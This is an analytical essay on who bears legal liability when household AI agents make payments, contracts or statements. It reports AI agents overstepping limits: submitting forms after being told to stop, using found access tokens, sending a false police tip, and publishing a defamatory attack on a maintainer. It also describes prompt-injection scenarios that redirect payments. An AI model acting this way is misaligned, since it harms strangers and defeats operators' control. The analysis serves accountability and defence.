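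These examples don't clearly cover prompt injection, because the attacker may never see the card number. The table applies the existing rules to the household's agent.

| What happened | Closest existing case | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a bill and pays too much | A helper exceeds their authority | The operator |
| A thief steals the card number from the agent's provider and uses it | A hacker steals details from a company | The bank, above the operator's limit |
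| Hidden text makes the agent reveal the card number, and a stranger uses it | A fraudster obtains details by deception | The bank, above the operator's limit |
| Hidden text makes the agent pay a stranger | Either a deceived helper or a hacked phone | Unclear |
| A fake bill fools the operator, who tells the agent to pay it | The consumer makes the payment | The operator |

In the fourth case, the bank would compare the agent to a bookkeeper who believes a false invoice. The operator gave the bookkeeper access, and the bookkeeper made the payment. The operator would compare the attack to a CFPB example in which a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and uses its payment app. The consumer set up the app, but the fraudster initiated the transfer.

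Much depends on whether a court thinks that whoever wrote the hidden text initiated the payment. The operator's comparison is strongest if the agent was doing something unrelated, such as checking the school calendar, and the text made it send money the operator hadn't asked it to send. The comparison is weaker if the operator asked the agent to pay a plumber and the agent accepted a false account number, since a human assistant could have made the same mistake. The operator also benefits from the Act's requirement that the bank prove a disputed transfer was authorised.

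The operator may be better off if an injected instruction makes the agent leak the card number than if it makes the agent pay the thief directly, even if the thief gets the same amount.

### Credit cards, wires and business accounts

Different rules apply to other kinds of payment.

| Payment | US rule | When the customer is bound | Customer's loss if not bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card or transfer from a consumer account | Regulation E | The person paying had actual authority, or the consumer furnished the access device | Usually $50 or $500, but more after a long delay |
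| Credit card | Regulation Z | The user had actual, implied or apparent authority, or the cardholder benefited | At most $50 |
| Wire, or transfer from a business account | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The customer authorised the order, or it passed an agreed security check | None, but the exceptions are narrow |

The $50 limit on a credit cardholder's liability applies only to unauthorised use. It doesn't cover charges by someone with apparent authority, meaning someone who seems to have permission because of what the cardholder did. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had given a pilot a fuel card and told him to use it only for certain flights. He charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. A federal appeals court held that the company had given him apparent authority by handing over the card, because the fuel sellers couldn't know about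 the restriction. The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent, because a shop can't see a spending limit in the agent's instructions.

An official comment on Regulation Z also makes cardholders liable for helpers who exceed their authority, until the cardholder notifies the issuer. Credit cards still have an advantage when the seller is at fault, because a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, whether a person or an agent ordered them. But operators may have fewer chances to use a card this way. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan is blocking agents from shopping with card details that customers give them.

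Article 4A is much harsher on the customer. If the bank and customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the order even if nobody authorised it. The customer can avoid the loss by proving that the order came neither from anyone they had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got the necessary information from a source the customer controlled. An agent that holds the customer's password could well be such a source. A freelancer whose agent pays bills from a business account should therefore keep even less money within its reach than a household would.

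### What the banks' terms say about agents

Banks have been adding terms about AI agents to their customer agreements. The 18 March version of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible if an agent misunderstands an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. Chase treats the agent's instructions as if the customer had given them personally, and does not promise to screen what the agent does. The agreement's definition of an agent includes software that acts "on behalf of, or at the instruction of" a person, even without any autonomy, so an ordinary budgeting app could qualify.

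Reports differ on when Chase's later changes take effect. National Law Review gives 1 January 2027, but More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* gives 27 October 2026. According to More, the new version forbids outside services from using customers' login details. The date affects when that ban starts, but not who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, because the March version already covered them.

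Wells Fargo's new terms take effect on 24 November 2026. In its customer summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank says it "may" treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. National Law Review describes the new Section 15 in stronger terms: customers use agents at their own risk, every transaction an agent starts counts as authorised, and the bank has no duty to monitor the agent.

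This is less of a change than it looks, because Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2025) already made customers responsible for all of a human delegate's actions, "including those you did not want or intend". The 2026 version, which took effect in May, has the same clause. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warns in More of "a liability transfer" to people who use agents. Customers have long taken this risk with relatives and bookkeepers.

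A human delegate has a separate login that the customer can restrict or cancel. An agent that uses the customer's own login exposes the customer to the same liability without those controls. A bank that holds customers liable for an agent's mistakes as it would for a delegate's should offer similar controls over agents.

PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reported on 20 November that Citi had also updated its user agreement to warn against using outside agents on its website and app. In a statement quoted by TechRadar, Citi holds customers who grant access "responsible for activities conducted through those agents". PNC's agreement for December goes further and prohibits outside agents from making transactions unless the bank specifically permits them, according to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*.

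Shops are making similar changes. Target's customer agreement now treats purchases through AI agents as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). If the household's agent orders twenty ink cartridges instead of two, Target can use that term to reject a claim that nobody authorised the order. The operator may still be able to return the extra cartridges under Target's normal policy. In a card dispute, Target could offer the term as evidence, but it doesn't bind the card issuer, which has to apply Regulation E or Regulation Z.

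### How far a contract can change the law

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, and the CFPB considers even an attempt to do so a violation. A bank's contract can still help show that a customer gave someone authority. Some of the new terms therefore repeat existing law, while others seem to go beyond it.

| Bank | Term | Probable effect on a consumer's transfer |
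|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | The customer answers for an agent that exceeds its authority | Little, because the official comment already says this about people |
| JPMorgan Chase | The customer answers for anyone who gets account information from the agent | Can't make the customer pay for a thief's transfers beyond the legal limits |
| JPMorgan Chase | The bank needn't investigate whether the agent had authority | The bank can act on the instruction, but must investigate if the customer later reports an error |
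| Wells Fargo | A delegate's transactions stay authorised until the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act on the customer's notice | Doubtful, because the exception in Regulation E ends when the customer notifies the bank |
| PNC | Agents may not make transactions without the bank's permission | The bank can cut off access, but a breach doesn't turn a theft into an authorised payment |

Both agreements allow for the law to override them. Wells Fargo makes customers solely responsible for delegates "unless prohibited by applicable law", and JPMorgan Chase accepts that a court may enforce its limits on liability only as far as the law permits. Customers who read only the stronger sentences may not realise that they can still dispute a payment.

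Some press coverage has the same problem. TechRadar reports that Citi's customers are fully at fault even if someone hacks their agent. That can't be right for every hack, because the CFPB considers a transfer unauthorised if a thief makes it with account details stolen from the agent's provider. Exame's *Bancos dos EUA restringem agentes de IA no acesso a contas* (2026) describes Chase's terms more carefully, as the bank's contractual position rather than a court's conclusion.

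The FAQs aren't binding law either. The CFPB calls them a compliance aid, and a court could interpret the Act differently. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. National Law Review reports that regulators have privately told banks the law on authorisation may need clarifying for autonomous software.

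An operator who thinks a payment was unauthorised should report it, whatever the contract says. The bank must investigate promptly, without waiting for the customer to send more information. The CFPB has penalised an institution for automatically rejecting disputes when the customer had paid the same merchant before. Rejecting every dispute that involves an agent, without checking who started the payment, would be a similar shortcut. At Wells Fargo, an investigation normally takes up to 10 business days. If the bank needs longer, it generally has to credit the disputed amount to the customer's account while it continues to investigate.

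### Telling the bank that the agent has no authority

Revoking an agent's token stops the agent from paying once the token no longer works. Notifying the bank is a separate step that, under Regulation E, ends the customer's liability for later transfers by the agent. Deleting the agent's app or telling the agent to stop doesn't notify the bank.

Suppose the operator calls the bank at 9:00 and says that the billing agent may no longer make payments. At 9:05 the agent pays a stranger $120. Under its terms for delegates, Wells Fargo might argue that it hadn't yet had a reasonable opportunity to act. The operator can answer that the exception in Regulation E has no such waiting period, and that the bank's clause doesn't apply where a regulation provides otherwise.

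Disconnecting the agent on the bank's own website should also help the operator, because the bank receives that request directly. If the payment service accepts the revoked token until it expires, and the agent makes a payment in that time, the operator has a good argument that the bank should bear the loss. The bank knew that the permission had ended and chose a system that didn't check for this.

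JPMorgan Chase requires customers to keep proof that they revoked their consent to the agent's actions in time, and to produce it on request. Wells Fargo's summary mentions only unspecified responsibilities for managing an agent's access. Keeping such proof is sensible whichever bank a customer uses. But a customer who called Chase and has no document from the agent's provider shouldn't lose their rights for that reason alone, because Regulation E requires notice to the bank and doesn't mention notice to the provider.

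National Law Review advises banks to prepare for these calls by recording the agent's name and provider, and to consider being able to change a customer's credentials and reset registered devices on request. This matters most when the agent has been using the customer's own login. An operator should note the time of the call and who took it, then change the password.

### What a separate account changes

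An operator who gives the agent the card number for the household's second current account, with instructions to pay six suppliers, is clearly furnishing an access device. If the agent pays the wrong amount, the bank will probably treat the payment as authorised, just as it would on the main account. The separate account caps the loss at the $800 calculated earlier, but the operator could lose that amount and have no right to a refund from the bank.

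The separate account does have a legal benefit for the other $18,000, which stays in the main account. The operator never gave the agent a way to pay from that account, so the exception for furnished devices can't apply to it. If money disappears from the main account, the operator can dispute the transfer as an ordinary theft. If the agent had used the operator's login, the bank could argue that the operator had furnished access to the whole balance and that the agent might have made any of the payments.

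The operator would lose that benefit by sharing the login as well as the card number. Automatic top-up would also weaken it, because the operator arranged the transfers from the main account, so they would be authorised even if the purchases that triggered them were not.

The separation also makes it easier to prove that a charge was unauthorized. If only the agent uses the card, the agent's records should show a matching request for every genuine payment. A charge with no matching request suggests that a thief has the number, in which case the legal limits should apply to the operator's loss.

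### Claims against the agent's provider

If the bank owes nothing, the operator may still have a claim against the company that makes or runs the agent. An instruction such as "never pay more than $250 for gas" does little to support a claim against the bank, which never saw it, but it is good evidence that the agent did something the operator had forbidden. The operator should save the instruction, the agent's replies and the bill. The provider will usually have more detailed logs, but it may have deleted them if the operator waits months to complain.

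The operator may recover little from the provider, because consumer software contracts commonly exclude responsibility for mistakes and cap damages at the fees paid over some period. If the operator pays $20 a month and the cap is twelve months' fees, the most they could recover is $240, even for a loss of $1,656. Courts don't enforce every such cap, but a lawsuit over that amount would rarely be worth the cost. If the operator runs an open-source agent on a laptop, there may be no provider to sue.

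Regulation E might also require some providers to investigate errors themselves, because its definition of a financial institution includes more than banks. The CFPB counts a bill payment service as one, even if it holds no money, provided it issues an access device and agrees to make electronic transfers for consumers. A provider that issues its own payment card or wallet for the agent to use might meet this test, but one that only stores the operator's card number probably doesn't.

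If the agent's provider counts as a financial institution under Regulation E, the operator might be able to recover even when the agent made a mistake. A transfer that the institution starts isn't "unauthorised" under the regulation, but an incorrect transfer is still an error that the institution must correct. If the agent sent $1,840 instead of $184, the operator could argue that the provider has to correct the payment. The provider would answer that its software only carried out the customer's request. I don't expect a provider to accept the operator's argument without a ruling from a court or the CFPB.

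The same reasoning could apply to a bank's own assistant. TechRadar reports that Citi's customers won't take on extra liability when they use the bank's AI tools. A customer choosing between the bank's agent and an outside one would reasonably count that as an advantage, though the bank's agent may be less likely to move savings to a competitor.

### Europe and the UK

European law puts more emphasis on consent. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment, and a record that someone used the right password isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The directive has no close equivalent of the American exception for furnished cards, so an operator could argue that consent to pay a $184 bill didn't extend to $1,840. The bank would reply that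 it received valid consent through a method the operator chose to share.

For an unauthorised payment with a lost or stolen card, an EU customer normally loses at most €50, and the UK's limit is £35. But customers who fail to keep their credentials safe, intentionally or through gross negligence, can lose the whole amount, so sharing a password is a risk. An American bank can't use a consumer's carelessness to make them bear more of the loss.

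Europe also has a licensed alternative to giving an agent the customer's login. A payment initiation service can start a payment from a customer's account with the customer's consent, and the bank can't refuse simply because an outside company is involved. If the payment turns out to be unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer, then recovers the money from the service if the service was at fault. These services must carry insurance or a comparable guarantee. An agent provider that held this licence, or worked through a company that did, would give its customers a much clearer way to get a refund than most American operators do.

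Since October 2024, UK banks have generally had to reimburse consumers who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer to a criminal, up to £85,000 per claim. American law usually treats such a payment as authorised, and Wells Fargo says so in its terms. The UK scheme was designed for cases where a person is deceived, so a bank might question a claim in which only the agent believed the false invoice. The scheme also doesn't cover honest mistakes, so a British household would have a better chance of recovering money from its bank if its agent paid a fake gas bill than if the agent misplaced a decimal point.

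## What else the operator answers for

The household's two agents, the reader and the payer, can lose little of the family's money. But the reader can email the school, and the card's spending cap won't protect a teacher if the reader wrongly accuses them of losing a child's coat.

A separate account limits what an agent can take from its operator. It protects other people much less, because an agent can harm them once it can publish, send or submit something. In three cases disclosed between December 2025 and October 2026, agents troubled strangers without using their operators' personal accounts.

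### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent with its own GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement, and he turned it down. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh's own post on The Shamblog, which has the same title, gives its length as 1,100 words. The agent published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity.

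Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply before the attack could become the accepted story about him. Ars Technica then covered the dispute using quotes that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him, and had to apologise. He thinks he was unusually well prepared, because he already knew about such agents and recognised this one.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's files. This was a careful way to protect the operator's data, but it didn't restrict what the agent could publish about other people. The setup also shielded the operator from Shambaugh, who could see the agent's name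 but not the operator's.

A later instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reprints the operator's statement, in which the operator describes very little supervision. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the hit piece drew complaints, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days. The agent's personality file included an instruction not to stand down when it was right.

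Nobody has verified this statement. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. If the agent did act without direction, the operator still chose to let an agent with those instructions answer its critics unsupervised. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account has since been inactive.

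### Thank-you notes from AI Village

In AI Village, a public experiment, the nonprofit Sage gives agents computers, a group chat and a goal. Each agent has its own Google Workspace account. On Christmas Day 2025, the goal was to do random acts of kindness. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs how an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 found the email address of Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, in the public record of a code change. The agent sent him six paragraphs of thanks, and Pike responded with a furious public post.

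He was one of many recipients. AI Village says its agents took the goal to mean sending hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers, two of whom complained, according to a summary quoted in It's FOSS's “F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious”. The agents had also sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists during an earlier two-week period. Most of those emails contained errors or made-up claims, though the agents had also invented most of the addresses.

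The harm was mainly wasted time and irritation. Pike could tell where the message came from because the address ended in agentvillage.org and the signature linked to the project. But when a label names only the model, people complain to the wrong company. The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw people blame Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment.

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied publicly that Sage had instructed the agents not to send unsolicited email, and probably should have done so sooner. Willison at first thought that Sage should disable the accounts instead. He then realised that an agent with an open browser could sign up for free webmail elsewhere, so some instruction was necessary. Sage could also have held each first message to a new recipient until a person approved it, and blocked webmail sites in the browser. The agents could still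 have organised events or run a shop, the tasks for which Sage gave them email.

### Forms on government websites

In the third case, the agents didn't need an account. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted sensitive forms, got around access restrictions and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic was running its own models, so it was both the provider and the operator.

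In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as admitting that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and wrote that it had seen someone matching the description nearby.

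The police could hardly have traced the tip, because the model left the name and contact fields blank, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Anthropic found the tip in its records on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic says all the cases had minimal real-world impact. That may be true, but the harm in this one was limited because the police system had already flagged the tip as spam and it never reached investigators, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

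Other agents did have relevant instructions. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) describes one that submitted a form despite an instruction to stop before the final step, and another that sent a real government form when the practice copy failed. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Mythos 5, a more powerful model, used access tokens it had found to query a government property map directly while trying to work out where a photo had been taken.

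Anthropic stopped the test that produced the tip, notified the agencies, moved some evaluations offline and restricted the models' web tools. Restricting the tools was the important step because there was no login to revoke. An operator who gives an agent an unrestricted browser lets it access every public form on the internet.

### Contracts the agent makes

Suppose the household asks its agent to arrange a $120 boiler service. The plumber emails back a $2,600 quote for a new boiler, and the agent replies, "Yes, please go ahead." The card can draw on only $400, but the plumber can still install the boiler and bill the family for $2,600.

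The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, makes his claim plausible. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, such a program can form a contract with another program, even if nobody knew the terms, or with a human, such as the plumber. The Act applies only where both sides have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their emails.

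Section 14 removes the objection that no human agreed to the new boiler, but leaves the rest to ordinary contract law. The family could still argue that the plumber knew, or should have known, that they wanted only a service. That argument would be weak if he had been in the house the day before and recommended a new boiler. The Act also helps some people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, but it has no matching rule for an operator whose own program makes the mistake.

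A spending cap therefore doesn't limit how much the operator can owe. The household can reduce the risk by telling suppliers in writing that only a named adult can accept a quotation. A rule in the agent's private instructions protects the household less, because the plumber never sees it.

### What the agent tells people

An agent can also cost someone money by giving them false information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Another page on the site said the discount didn't apply to travel already completed, and the airline refused his claim. Air Canada argued it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. The tribunal held the airline responsible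 for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The tribunal decides small claims, and its rulings don't bind other courts. Moffatt was also a customer relying on a company's website, and a private family might owe less care to the people it deals with. But if the household's agent sells the old car and falsely tells the buyer that the brakes are new, the family shouldn't expect to avoid liability by saying the agent wrote the message.

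### Carelessness and defamation

Someone who has no contract with the operator would usually have to prove negligence. That means showing that the operator owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would, and caused a loss that the law compensates. If the agent sends a tree surgeon to the wrong address and he fells a neighbour's apple tree, the neighbour has that kind of loss. The operator might argue that the agent was a reputable product and had never made such a mistake. That defence is much weaker if the agent had already mixed up two addresses and the operator still let it book work unchecked.

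Pike would struggle to bring a similar claim, because courts rarely award negligence damages for annoyance alone. The main US law on unsolicited email mostly covers commercial messages, so it probably wouldn't help him either.

For an attack like the one on Shambaugh, the natural claim is defamation, which requires a false statement of fact, and an accusation of prejudice may count as opinion. If US courts considered him a private individual, he would generally have to show that the operator was at least careless, and the statement about supervision would be useful evidence. If they considered him a public figure, he would have to show that the operator knew the post was false or had serious doubts about it. An operator who never read the post could cite that in defence, so the law might treat an inattentive operator better than one who read the draft.

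Shambaugh would also have to find the operator. He could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order GitHub to hand over the account's details, but US courts usually want evidence of a viable claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker. An operator who used a throwaway email address might still be untraceable.

Criminal law has a similar gap. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to knowingly give the police false information, but the law refers to "a person", as Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) points out. The model isn't a person, and nothing in these reports suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew of the tip when the model sent it.

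### Why agency law fits poorly

A simpler approach would be to treat an AI agent as an agent in the legal sense, which is someone who agrees to act for another person, called the principal, and under that person's control. An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee does in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful, and the employee is liable too.

An AI agent can't agree to legal duties, be sued or own money to pay damages, so it can't be held liable as an employee can. An employer can often avoid liability for harm an employee causes on a private errand. If that defence applied to software, MJ Rathbun's operator could argue that the agent's job was to fix code and that attacking people fell outside it. If that argument succeeded, Shambaugh would have no one to sue.

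The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law avoids this by treating a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way nobody expected. The operator is still answerable, but the injured person loses the main advantage of the employer's rule, because someone whose drill injures a neighbour normally pays only if they were careless or the law imposes strict liability. The neighbour with the felled apple tree might therefore have a harder case against the household than if a human assistant had made the same booking.

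### Work that permissions leave to the operator

A mail host can enforce a list of recipients, but the operator has to decide who belongs on it. The rules for Anthropic's form-filling test listed forbidden actions, and whoever wrote them forgot about forms. It works better here to refuse submissions by default and have the operator list the few websites where the agent may submit something.

The agent also needs a named owner whom outsiders can reach. In the household, this could be one parent, whose name and address appear under every email the agent sends. The school would then know whom to call about the coat. Shambaugh wants operators to be traceable in the same way. Some people have good reasons to stay anonymous online, and for them a platform could hold the name privately and pass on complaints.

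Someone has to read the records while there is still time to act on them. MJ Rathbun's operator had the agent blog about its work so that he could follow along, but the public could read a bad post as soon as he could. Anthropic had a full record of the false tip but didn't find it for 72 days. The household could check the agent's sent mail every evening for the first month and less often after that, as long as messages to new recipients are still held for approval.

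The operator should revoke access that the agent no longer needs. This includes its token for the parents' association website once the summer fair is over, and its access to a blog that nobody needs it to write.

When an agent harms someone, the operator has to repair the harm. The operator of the crabby-rathbun account could have taken away the agent's ability to publish, held its posts for review or switched it off, although a comment from the account claimed that an operator can do little beyond adding a note to an agent's instructions. The agent wrote an apology, but the original attack stayed online. A better response would have been to take the attack down, publish a correction under the operator's control and answer Shambaugh directly. The operator should keep a copy of anything removed, since the injured person may need it. For that reason, Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the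 account.

An operator should act quickly to repair an agent's mistake. According to Ghaffary, US officials said after Anthropic's disclosure that they now require AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with incidents involving their models. That announcement was aimed at companies, but a family whose agent has sent the school a false message should call the school the same day.

### Developers, deployers and platforms

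Operators can't do all of this alone. A consensus report from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts least privilege first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It spreads responsibility across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and concludes that none of them can make agents reliable and secure alone. A deployer is whoever puts an agent to work, which in the household means the operator. Earlier cases suggest how the division applies to least privilege:

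| Party | What it controls | What happened when it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent or its tools | Which permissions the software requests | gogcli requested full control of a Gmail account by default |
| Cloud platform or other service | Which permissions exist, and whether anything enforces them | Railway offered no token limited to managing domains |
| Deployer | Which permissions the agent gets, and for how long | PocketOS left a powerful token where its agent could find it |

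Shared responsibility can become an excuse, because each party can point to what the others should have done. The contributors in Singapore seem aware of this. They note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use those methods.

### Whether the operator or the provider should answer

Shambaugh calls for rules on operator liability and for platforms to have a duty to enforce them. His case is a good argument for this, because the operator chose the agent's instructions and accounts and was the only one who could see everything it did. The operator switched between models from several companies, so that no single provider saw all of the agent's activity.

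But an operator can't easily judge the model itself. After its models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and recreated parts of them in simulation. In one simulated test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. These cyberattack exercises are weak evidence of how a model would handle paying bills, but no household could run such a comparison for any task, and six months of correctly paid gas bills wouldn't reveal the difference between the models.

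Providers don't judge reliability very well either. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It's roughly right that only providers can assess a model, but that doesn't mean operators can safely rely on the assessment.

Two of Anthropic's own form submissions suggest how to divide responsibility between the operator and the model. The false police tip came from a gap in the instructions, which is the kind of mistake an operator makes. In the other case, a model submitted a form after an instruction to stop, so the operator had done its part properly and the model failed. Anthropic says that Claude should behave appropriately even when other safeguards fail.

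A fair rule would let the injured person claim from the operator first, since a stranger shouldn't have to work out which model wrote an email. The operator could then recover the money from the provider if the model had failed to follow a clear instruction in ordinary use. Under present contracts, the operator's claim would often fail because of the same caps on damages that limit claims over mistaken payments. Until that changes, operators will sometimes pay for faults they could not have detected, which is a good reason to keep an agent from dealing with strangers unless its task requires it.
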